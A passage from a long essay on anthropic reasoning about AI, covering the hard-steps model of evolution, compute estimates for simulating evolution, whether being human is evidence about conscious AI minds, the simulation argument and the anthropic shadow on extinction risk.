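Someone undecided between SIA and SSA could average their answers. If she gave each rule a credence of 1/2 and started from even odds, her credence in Non-hard Intelligence would be about 3/4. But two thirds of that credence would come from SIA, and the complaint against the presumptuous philosopher is that SIA makes the biological evidence almost irrelevant. Anyone who shares the complaint has to look for features of Earth's history that observers were not bound to find.

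### Intelligence in other branches of life

Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits, provides evidence of this kind. Our existence guarantees that whatever human intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, and they remember, use tools and communicate by sight. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years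 ago, use tools too, and some recognise themselves in mirrors.

Suppose a hundred lineages besides ours descend from the worm, each with the same chance of evolving a brain as capable as a crow's. If that chance is one in a million, the probability that at least one lineage does so is about one in ten thousand. If it is one in ten, at least one success is almost certain. Observing clever animals outside our own line therefore favours the one-in-ten figure by about ten thousand to one, and SSA does not cancel this evidence.

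The calculation assumes that the lineages are independent, but they share a planet and an ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the Earth's geology or its place in the Solar System could be unusually favourable to all of them. A single event could also have helped several lineages. If the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs cleared the way for clever birds as well as clever mammals, ravens and elephants may owe their intelligence to the same luck as we do, though octopuses are harder to explain this way.

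The shared ancestor is a bigger worry for AI. It already had a nervous system, and Shulman and Bostrom say nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and many share regulatory genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor of those animals already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of early neurons might have made large brains possible and taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

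An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could never extend to human-level thought, just as the methods chess programs use to beat people don't easily transfer to other tasks. And the step from crows or elephants to humans could still have been very hard, since no other living species has human-level intelligence. But that isn't strong evidence, because the first species to develop advanced technology may take over the niche or drive its competitors to extinction. Most civilizations would then find themselves alone on their planets even if the step were easy.

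The animals are therefore evidence against hypotheses on which it was extremely hard for primitive nervous systems to evolve into the brains of crows and octopuses. We can infer little from them about what happened before or after.

### Picking locks against the clock

When we evolved is another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Shulman and Bostrom assume that the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. We therefore evolved about four fifths of the way between the Earth's formation and the time it becomes uninhabitable.

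Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that such a late arrival suggests intelligence is rare. The average time intelligence needs to evolve could be much shorter than the time a planet stays habitable, much longer, or about the same. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought a close match was unlikely, since he saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun. That leaves the possibility that intelligence usually needs far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. It would then evolve on only a few planets, and would tend to arrive late on those.

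Evolution may have had to pass through certain transitions in sequence. A transition is a hard step if its expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) compares such steps to picking locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most people fail, and we hear only from those who succeed. In one successful run, the times are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks open much faster than the rest, but the three hard ones take similar times. Replacing one of the hard locks with one that takes a million years on average would make no visible difference, because we would still hear only from people who opened it within the hour.

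The mathematics is short. Suppose that a step has a small constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. The chance that it happens by time t is then about λt. If two steps must happen in order and the first happens at time s, the second has only t − s left. Adding up the possibilities for every value of s gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps:

P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now let T be the length of the habitable window. Dividing this by the same expression with T in place of t gives the chance that the steps were finished by t, given that they were finished by T:

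P(finished by t | finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel, so the result doesn't depend on how hard each step is. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) gives a general formula for the timing of every step, which leads to the same result for the last one. On average, the steps divide the window into equal parts of length T/(n + 1), including the time left over after the last step.

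If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion years remain, t/T is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's result that, with seven steps, only 21% of planets like ours with intelligent life would have produced it this early. This matches the formula, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing in the first 80% of the window | Average time left over (billion years) |
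|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.4 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 |

Seven steps is a soft limit, because an outcome with a 21% chance is not surprising. But the evidence rules out hundreds of steps. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) applies Bayes' rule to the same observation. With n steps, the likelihood of finishing at exactly 80% of the window is proportional to n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. This is 1 for one step, rises to about 2 for four or five, and falls to 1.8 for seven and 0.3 for twenty. Our date of arrival therefore favours four steps over one by only two to one.

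The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long the Earth stays habitable. Carter originally assumed that this would be the Sun's main lifetime of about ten billion years. We would then have arrived near the middle, which suggested only one or two hard steps. He later revised the number upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) adds that the total could be larger than Earth's history suggests. Even the earliest known life was very complex, so some hard steps may have happened elsewhere before life reached the Earth. Others may still lie ahead of us.

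### What the timing reveals about brains

Because the λs cancel, a small number of hard steps doesn't mean intelligence was likely to evolve. Five steps that each had a chance of one in 10²⁰⁰ would together be as improbable as Hard Intelligence, and any observers who did evolve would still see the same timing. The model does rule out luck spread over hundreds of steps. For example, observer selection could not have steadily accelerated the evolution of our ancestors over the last few billion years.

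The model is more informative about the recent past. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about:

6 × 6 million / 4.5 billion = 0.8%

So at most one hard step probably separates us from that common ancestor. Shulman reaches a similar conclusion about the whole period since the first primates.

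This matters for AI because engineers don't have to repeat all of evolution. They have computers, so they don't need to reinvent multicellular life. If the hard steps came early, they may have no counterpart in AI research. But the model still allows one hard step between apes and humans. If there was such a step, Shulman suggests, AI as capable as a chimpanzee or a mouse might give little warning of human-level AI. It isn't obvious why a step that was hard for evolution would be quick for engineers. One possible reason is that they can study human brains and behaviour.

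Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model misses one kind of luck. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet with life, but that the first kind to appear prevents others from developing. If only one kind in a billion can evolve into a human-level brain, nearly all of these planets will never produce one. On the few that do, evolution takes the usual amount of time, so their inhabitants see nothing odd in the dates. They can't infer this sort of luck from the timing, because it depends on which kind of nervous system appeared first rather than on a long wait.

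The model also assumes that a completed step is permanent. But an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that had completed it, and evolution would have to start that step again. On planets where intelligence evolves, such steps would tend to come closer to the end, because a long interval would leave more time for a disaster. Carter's model would then underestimate the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe.

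### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge the whole model in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. Carter saw no reason why our arrival should have been delayed if intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues reply that the Earth caused the delay, because for most of its history it couldn't have supported creatures like us.

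Oxygen is the main example. The atmosphere contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people can't live for long with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The Earth has therefore been reliably habitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Open fires need more oxygen, about 88% of the present level. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though less of it.

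Five popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with nuclei, animals, and our own species. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But a step might appear to have happened only once for other reasons. The first organisms to make the transition may have used up the resources or changed the environment so that no others could repeat it. Other lineages may also have made it and died out without leaving recognisable traces.

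Plants show how such traces could vanish. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired the structures that carry out photosynthesis by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* appears to have done the same with different bacteria about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.

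Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025) that hard steps would explain two important facts that environmental delays would produce only by coincidence. The great transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are similar to the time that remains. He also thinks the apparent emptiness of the universe requires some very improbable step. If that step wasn't slow, it must have had only one chance to happen, as with the nervous systems that get stuck.

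The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. If five hard steps had happened in a window of 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation would be nearly 0.8 billion, so the observed spacing is more regular than the model would usually produce. Researchers have also used even spacing to decide which transitions count as hard steps, so the regularity is partly a result of their choices.

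Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines hard steps with environmental delays. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen began perhaps half a billion years before oxygen accumulated in the air, and complex cells took more than a billion years to transform the planet. If no further hard step could happen during these delays, which Watson puts at about 1.5 billion years in total, the average time of the last step becomes:

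(n × T + 1.5) / (n + 1)

If the window is 5.7 billion years long and we arrived 80% of the way through it, the best value of n, the number of hard steps, falls from 4 to about 2.7. Watson counts the emergence of our own species as one of these steps, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. That leaves one or two earlier steps, probably photosynthesis and perhaps complex cells.

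Mills and colleagues doubt that the evolution of our species was a hard step. Tool use, problem-solving and awareness of what others can see occur in other animals, and humans may have eliminated their closest rivals. The oxygen record can't settle the question, because it explains why no species like us evolved before about 400 million years ago but not what happened afterwards.

Astronomers may be able to test the two views by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of old Earth-like planets. Many should have it if there are no hard steps, but almost none should if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. The result would have limited relevance to AI, since building AI doesn't require engineers to reproduce photosynthesis. But Mills and colleagues' explanation of why we arrived so late removes one reason for thinking that intelligence itself was improbable.

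### Does an early start show that life is easy?

Life appeared within about half a billion years of the Earth's formation. This may not be evidence that life begins easily, though many people think it is. In the hard-steps model, if seven hard steps all happened within 5.5 billion years, the first would happen after about 0.7 billion years on average, even if it would normally take trillions of years.

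Brewer and colleagues measure how much the early start is worth. They suppose that life begins on a habitable planet at a constant rate of λ per billion years, and that it took 0.5 billion years on Earth. Observers today are bound to find that life began at some point in the last 4.5 billion years. Taking that as given, the likelihood of such an early start is:

λ × e^(−0.5λ) / (1 − e^(−4.5λ))

This is greatest when λ is about 2, where it equals 0.74. As λ approaches zero, it falls only to 1/4.5, or 0.22. An early start therefore favours the best-fitting rate over an extremely low one by only about 3.3 to one. Brewer and colleagues also consider the evidence that we exist now instead of at some other time in the habitable window. If the window is ten billion years long, the combined evidence favours the best-fitting rate by about seven to one, which is still far too little to rule out life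 being extremely rare.

A 2002 analysis by Lineweaver and Davis found much stronger evidence that life begins easily. Brewer later showed that most of this strength came from their prior, since they had unintentionally chosen one that favoured high rates. Very low rates remain plausible under a prior that treats each tenfold range of rates as equally likely.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

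Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, engineers would need enough computing power to copy the process. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much, considering only nervous systems. They started with the world's 10¹⁹ insects and assumed that each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, engineers would have to run these 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than in life.

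The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations per second of the neuron's activity, and a more realistic one needs about a million. Still more detailed models could need ten thousand times as many, while cruder ones that treat groups of neurons together could need a thousand times fewer than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom put the total requirement at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. Multiplying out their figures gives 10³⁴ at the low end, but this makes little difference to their argument. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would bring them only to about 10³¹.

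Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection favours traits other than intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and the same fatal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a better-designed search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no good way to choose between these figures. They concluded that the case for human-level AI couldn't rest on repeating evolution by brute force. If Hard Intelligence were true, simulating evolution on one planet would not be enough.

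### The evidence from AI itself

Engineers have since made great progress without repeating evolution. The 2012 estimate was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year, which is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations each, according to public estimates, or about two trillionths of the low end. Even a 2026 run with a hundred times as many operations would fall short of the low end by a factor of six billion.

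Systems produced by such training runs can discuss almost any subject, write working software and solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve. Whether they already count as human-level depends on the definition. Shulman and Bostrom used a demanding one: systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. But these abilities are direct evidence of what engineers can build. Our existence did not guarantee that we would find this evidence, since people could easily have lived in a world where AI research had stalled. The evidence is like sonar in this respect, which observers might or might not have found on their planet, so we can use it without choosing between SIA and SSA.

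For abilities that AI systems already have, this evidence far outweighs the evolutionary argument. The same is true of flight, which Moravec used as a comparison. Before the first aeroplanes, birds were a good reason to think that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody needs that reason now. The evolutionary record could still be useful for judging abilities that AI systems lack, but the results of recent attempts to build those abilities are likely to be more informative than evidence from animals such as octopuses.

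The success of AI doesn't show that intelligence was easy for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom wrote too early to consider this evidence, but we can extend their two scenarios to cover it. Today's language models learn from an enormous quantity of text written by people, and no such text existed until human-level intelligence had evolved. If we owe our intelligence to extraordinary luck, we owe that text to the same luck, and learning from it could still be far easier than evolving intelligence was.

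The success of AI could therefore have been fairly likely under either scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of building such systems from human writing was 80% under Non-hard Intelligence and 40% under Hard Intelligence. Their existence would then double the odds of Non-hard Intelligence, which is a modest shift.

The shift would be larger for some versions of Hard Intelligence than for others. AI developers use networks of simple units and improve them through many small adjustments. If general reasoning had depended on some subtle property of living neurons, this should not have worked. Its success therefore counts against the idea that early neurons had an extraordinary hidden design. It counts much less against the idea that the hard part was evolving a species that talks and passes on what it learns, because the training data already contain what that species learned.

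Systems that learn without human examples offer a fairer comparison with evolution. Some programs have mastered chess and Go by playing only against themselves, but their designers gave them the rules and a clear measure of success, and the skills they learned are narrow. A system that developed human-level reasoning in a simulated world, without learning from human writing, would be much stronger evidence that brains like ours are easy to evolve. It still wouldn't be evidence about how often life begins or complex cells appear, because its designers would have started with a working computer.

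## Does being human tell us how many AI minds there will be, or whether they are conscious?

If people build conscious AI minds in enormous numbers, almost every observer who ever exists will be an AI, and a randomly chosen observer would almost certainly be an AI too. Some writers infer from our being human that few AI minds will ever exist, or that AI systems won't be conscious. This is the Doomsday argument with AI minds in place of future people.

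The idea that AI minds could outnumber us has some expert support. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. Assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that five years later such minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. That is about an eighth of the people now alive, so the argument depends on further growth. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

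Suppose there are only two possibilities, each with a prior of 1/2. Either no AI is ever conscious, or there are 999 conscious AI minds for every human. The number of humans is the same in both cases. Under SSA, with all conscious beings in the reference class, you were certain to be human in the first case and had one chance in a thousand in the second:

P(no conscious AI | human) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 1,000/1,001

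The odds have moved from even to 1,000 to 1. Under SIA they stay even, because SIA gives more weight to the hypothesis with the larger population, which cancels this shift, as it does in the Doomsday argument.

FIC gives the same answer as SSA here, yet Brewer and colleagues describe being a conscious human as only weak evidence that humans are a large share of conscious beings. How weak it is depends on the prior. If humans are a fraction f of conscious beings, the likelihood of being human is f. Someone who considers every value of f equally likely will raise her credence that humans are the majority from 1/2 to 3/4, as Alice did with Wales. If she instead considers each tenfold range of f from 10⁻¹² to 1 equally likely, her credence that humans make up more than a tenth of conscious beings rises from 1/12 to 9/10. Being human is only slight evidence for a share of 80% over one of 40%,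 but it is strong evidence against a share of one in a billion.

### Weighing minds by their size

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the problem that if mice and fish are conscious, humans are already a tiny minority of conscious beings. A random draw from all conscious beings would then almost never pick a human. Counting observer-moments instead of beings doesn't help, because animals also have far more of those than humans do.

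Pereira's solution is to weight each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it, meaning how much conscious experience that mind contains. There are more countries than oceans, but a random point on the Earth's surface is more likely to be in an ocean. In the same way, a random point in all conscious experience could easily fall in a human mind even though other animals outnumber us. The weighting also avoids a sudden jump at the threshold of consciousness, where a creature with almost no experience would otherwise count as much as a person.

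Pereira uses this weighting to argue that we will probably never create a superintelligent AI, defined, following David Chalmers, as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If we create one, Pereira argues, we or our AI systems will probably create many, and their huge minds will account for most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. But our own experience should be fairly typical of all conscious experience, so such minds probably don't account for most of it. The argument also applies to a single superintelligence if it is large enough.

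The argument doesn't identify what would stop us from building superintelligence. We might destroy ourselves first, or it might be much harder to build than people expect. Pereira adds that the argument makes even human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over ten miles long.

### Never built, or never conscious?

A forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, uses similar reasoning to reach a different conclusion. Its author imagines that people build transformative AI but fail to align it with human interests, and that AI systems then fill the universe. If those systems were conscious, we should expect to be among them. The author takes the fact that we are human as a slight reason to think they won't be conscious, but gives the argument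 little weight and is more inclined to doubt that such reasoning can predict a civilization's future from inside it.

The more probability one of the two conclusions gains, the less the other can gain. Suppose someone starts with the priors below and that conscious superintelligences would count for 999 times as much as humans.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After SSA's update on being human |
|---|---|---|
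| Nobody builds superintelligence | 20% | 40% |
| Someone builds it, and it isn't conscious | 30% | 60% |
| Someone builds it, and it is conscious | 50% | 0.1% |

The update nearly eliminates the last hypothesis but leaves the odds between the other two at 2 to 3, so superintelligence is still more likely than not. Evidence that engineers can build it would shift probability towards the hypothesis in the second row, under which the forum post's conclusion is true and Pereira's is false.

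Pereira therefore needs a reason to think that superintelligent AI would be conscious, and discusses the best-known argument that it wouldn't be. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written instructions. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by manipulating symbols. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either, although brains do, and that engineers could in any case build a machine that works the way a brain does. These are reasons to think that conscious AI is possible, but Pereira's conclusion requires the stronger claim that an unconscious superintelligence is unlikely.

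### The same argument about insects

Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, observes that there are at least about a billion insects for every human. If insects were conscious, it would be very surprising not to be one, so our being human seems to be powerful evidence that they aren't. Pruss doubts that this is a good argument. We could block it by treating ourselves as random draws from intelligent observers only, but Pruss worries that this restriction is ad hoc. If we may exclude creatures less intelligent than we are, we could equally well exclude everyone who isn't at exactly our level. The first restriction wouldn't affect Pereira's argument about AI, since AI minds could be highly intelligent, but the second would block it by excluding superintelligences.

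A reader of Pruss's blog objects that anyone able to understand the difference between humans and insects would already know which she was. In God's Coin Toss, by contrast, a person can wonder which room she is in. Pruss suggests in reply that we may be able to use evidence in a different order from the one in which we learned it, so someone who has always known that she is human could still ask how probable this was.

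Another reader objects that a person with different parents would be a different person, so nobody could have been born as anything else. Pruss thinks this argument would rule out too much. A man can use DNA evidence to find out whether someone is his father, even if he could not have existed with any other father.

These replies show at most that we can set aside the knowledge that we are human, not which beings belong in the reference class once we do. If the class contains only beings who can't tell whether they are human, it excludes any AI that knows what it is. Being human is then certain under both hypotheses, so SSA leaves the odds even. Bostrom objected that very narrow classes make some ordinary evidence useless, but that only supports a wider class in general, not the inclusion of insects or AI systems in particular.

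Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, accepts the conclusion about insects and tries to find a sound argument for it. By the simple version of the argument, Standish, who comes from Australia, could also infer that Chinese people aren't conscious, because China has about fifty times Australia's population. That would be absurd. Standish answers that about 80% of people aren't Chinese, so not being Chinese is no surprise. By Bayes' rule, it favours the absurd hypothesis by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25, and everything else we know about Chinese people easily outweighs that. With a billion insects or 999 AI minds per human, the factor would be much larger.

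Standish asks how much a random conscious animal would weigh, which avoids relying on how biologists classify animals. Small animals are so numerous that, if even the tiniest worms were conscious, only about one conscious animal in 100,000 would weigh more than ten kilograms. Standish concludes with 99.7% confidence that not all animals are conscious. The same method gives only about 90% confidence that some mammals aren't conscious, which Standish considers too weak to rule out that all mammals are.

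Standish also allows that the result may concern who belongs in the reference class and not who is conscious. The same may be true for AI. Finding ourselves human might show only that AI minds don't belong in our reference class, and then we could infer nothing from it about whether they will exist or what they will feel.

### Minds that don't exist yet

Most of the AI minds in the argument lie in the future. Pereira defends counting them with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Experimenters give emeralds to three people, and centuries later their successors give emeralds to 5,000 others. You have an emerald but don't know which century you live in. The later century is the better bet, because if everyone bets that way, 5,000 people win and only three lose. The possibility that the 5,000 haven't been born yet is no reason to bet on the earlier century.

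Leslie's example leaves out the uncertainty that matters for AI. In his example, you know both groups will exist but not which one you are in, whereas we know we live before the AI minds but not whether they will ever exist. To match our situation, the experimenters would have to toss a fair coin after giving out the first three emeralds, and hand out the other 5,000 only if it landed heads. Under SSA, someone who knew she was among the first three would favour tails by 5,003 to 3, or almost 1,700 to 1, before the toss. Carlsmith finds this kind of prediction very implausible in the case of the red jacket.

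A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point with larger numbers. Two universes each contain 10¹¹ humans, who build AGI and die out. In one universe the AGI isn't conscious, and in the other it multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious minds. Humans in both universes who follow SSA will be confident, by about 10³⁹ to 1, that they are in the universe without conscious AGI. Half of them will be wrong. Another reader replies that only about one in 10³⁹ of all observers will be wrong. But the AI minds can tell which universe they are in without SSA, because they can see what they are. A human deciding whether to trust SSA should probably look at how well it works for humans.

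### Measuring a mind

Pereira's version also needs a way to measure minds. Pereira suggests something like Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory meant to capture how conscious a system is, but leaves open whether humans would outweigh the other animals on such a measure.

The answer depends heavily on which weighting we choose. Suppose we weight by number of neurons. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ and a small insect about 10⁵. With a billion insects per person, insects have 10¹⁴ neurons for every 10¹¹ of ours, so they outweigh us by 1,000 to 1 and we are still atypical. If we weight by the square of the number of neurons instead, we outweigh them by 1,000 to 1. The only apparent reason to prefer the square is that it makes us typical.

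Pereira introduces the weighting partly because it explains why we aren't animals. Standish explains the same fact without the weighting, by denying that most animals are conscious. If Standish is right and each mind counts equally, a single vast superintelligence would be one observer among billions, and the fact that we are human would be almost no evidence against its existence.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, doubts that anyone can count observers in the way these arguments require. No physical theory specifies which systems have experiences, so we can't use one to assign a probability to "I am a conscious observer". Burock argues that if we instead defined observers by their structure or behaviour, we might as well count ants, whose colonies are easier to define. The simple example with 999 AI minds partly avoids this objection, since each hypothesis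 stipulates how many minds are conscious. Pereira's argument doesn't avoid it, because it requires us to compare the amount of experience in very different minds. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents similarly questioned whether human and digital welfare can be compared at all.

### Artificial minds that seem human

So far we have assumed that everyone knows whether they are human or artificial. In 2003 Bostrom published an argument about artificial minds that don't know. An advanced civilization might simulate its own ancestors in such detail that the simulated people would be conscious and have experiences like ours. Someone who seems to live on Earth in the twenty-first century could then be an original human or a simulated one.

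According to Carlsmith, Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history would take up to 10³⁶ operations. He also estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it would finish in about a millionth of a second. The simulation would cover only people's brains and as much of their surroundings as they would notice, so distant stars could be simulated in very little detail. Pereira objects that no computer can simulate its entire universe in real time, because it would have to simulate itself as well, but Bostrom's estimate doesn't assume a simulation of the entire universe.

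Bostrom's formula for the simulated fraction of people with experiences like ours uses three quantities. Let p be the fraction of civilizations that reach technological maturity, q the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If every civilization has about the same number of people before maturity, then:

simulated fraction = pqN / (pqN + 1)

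If p and q are both 1% and N is a million, the fraction is 100/101. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost no mature civilizations devote significant resources to simulating their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. He argues that if we knew the third was true, our credence that we are in a simulation should equal the simulated fraction. He doesn't claim to know which is true, and in 2008 he tentatively put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

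The argument assumes that simulated people can be conscious. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 88% that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences, compared with 70% for a machine-learning system.

Simulated people reverse the effect of both rules for counting observers. The table shows the credence that 999 artificial minds exist for every human, given a prior of 1/2.

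| What the artificial minds are like | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| They know that they are artificial | 1/1,001 | 1/2 |
| Their experiences are like ours | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 |

In the second row, everyone is in your situation whether or not the simulations exist, so under SSA your situation is not evidence either way. Under SIA it is evidence for the simulations, because they increase the number of people you might be. This can turn a tiny prior into near certainty. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a billion simulated people exist for every original human. SIA multiplies the odds by about a billion, to 1,000 to 1 in favour. If you accept those odds, you should also be almost certain that you are one of the simulated people.

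Carlsmith suspects that SIA would favour a civilization obsessed with simulating your exact present moment even more strongly than one running ordinary ancestor simulations. It would favour an infinite universe more strongly still, but it is unclear how to count observers in such a universe. He is therefore unsure what SIA implies about our situation.

SSA can also provide evidence against simulations if the reference class includes the people who run them. Carlsmith points out that an advanced civilization might have many more citizens than simulated ancestors. If it had 1,000 citizens for each simulated person, experiences like ours would be rare, and under SSA the fact that we have them would be evidence against the existence of such civilizations. *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* also uses Doomsday-style reasoning to argue that we are not in a simulation.

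### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's reliance on estimates about computers is a weakness. If we are in a simulation, our evidence comes from the simulated world, and computers outside it may be quite different. It is also unclear why we should trust these estimates while doubting that the stars are real, when the evidence for the stars seems at least as good.

He keeps only a limit on which beliefs we can hold at the same time. If you believe that almost everyone in your kind of situation is in a simulation, and nothing in your evidence sets you apart from them, you can't also be confident that you are an exception. Suppose your credence is 0.2 that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 999,999 to 1. Your credence that this is true and that you are unsimulated can then be at most a millionth of 0.2, or one in five million.

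To support this limit, Carlsmith describes a scientist in a white room with a red button. If she presses it, a computer will create a billion simulated people whose experiences exactly match hers. When she is about to press it, she shouldn't be sure both that the button will work and that she is the original. Carlsmith thinks it would make little difference if the copies saw slightly different specks of light, since no pattern of specks is more likely for an original than for a copy.

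Carlsmith then considers a stranger case, in which a government announces that it will simulate a billion civilizations of squid people and no humans. You have hands, so you are not one of the squid. But a civilization of lions might have simulated humans who wrongly believe that they will simulate squid. If this is as likely as humans simulating squid, having hands is not much evidence that you are outside a simulation. Carlsmith finds this counterintuitive, but his best guess is that the reasoning works here too. He now distrusts any hypothesis on which he is not simulated but simulated minds of any kind greatly outnumber people who seem to live early in history.

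We could satisfy the limit by becoming more confident that we are in a simulation or less confident that there will be many simulations, but the limit doesn't determine which belief we should give up.

*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) argues for the first option, and claims that even a small chance of many simulations is enough. Suppose that if you are not in a simulation, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every original person. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds that you are in a simulation must then be at least 10 to 1. Your credence that you are an original divides into nine parts for a world without simulations and one part for a world with them. In a world with them, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as to be an original, which adds 100 parts for being simulated.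 The odds are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

SIA gives these odds to someone whose priors for the two worlds are 90% and 10%. A follower of SSA with the same priors, counting only people like herself, would leave the second world at 10% and conclude that she has about a 10% chance of being simulated. She would reject Thomas's starting point, because on her view learning that she was an original would make a world full of simulations much less likely than 10%. Carlsmith also thinks we can reject it, because forecasters who estimate how many simulations our descendants will run usually assume that we are not in one, and so haven't yet considered the simulation argument.

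Thomas argues that discovering simulations in our own world could be evidence that we are not in a simulation ourselves. Suppose the original world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more, and all have the same population. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 run any simulations. Someone who knew this and found that her own world runs simulations should raise her credence that she lives in the original world from 1/10,101 to 1/101.

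## Does our survival tell us how dangerous AI is?

No AI system has killed everyone, but if one had, nobody would be alive to observe it. The same is true of asteroids, supervolcanoes and any other possible cause of human extinction. Researchers disagree about whether our survival is still evidence that such risks are small.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record makes these risks look smaller than they are. A catastrophe that kills all observers, or stops them from evolving, leaves nobody to find its traces. We could never discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth within the last million years, for example, so finding no trace of one doesn't show that the chance of such an impact is negligible. The "anthropic shadow" is the range of events that we can't find in our past for this reason.

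Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Since we exist, either it didn't happen or we survived it. Bayes' rule gives:

P(it happened | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

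If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The actual chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as large, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate based on the past would be too low by this factor. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they think we should have no confidence in estimates based on the past for events that nobody could survive.
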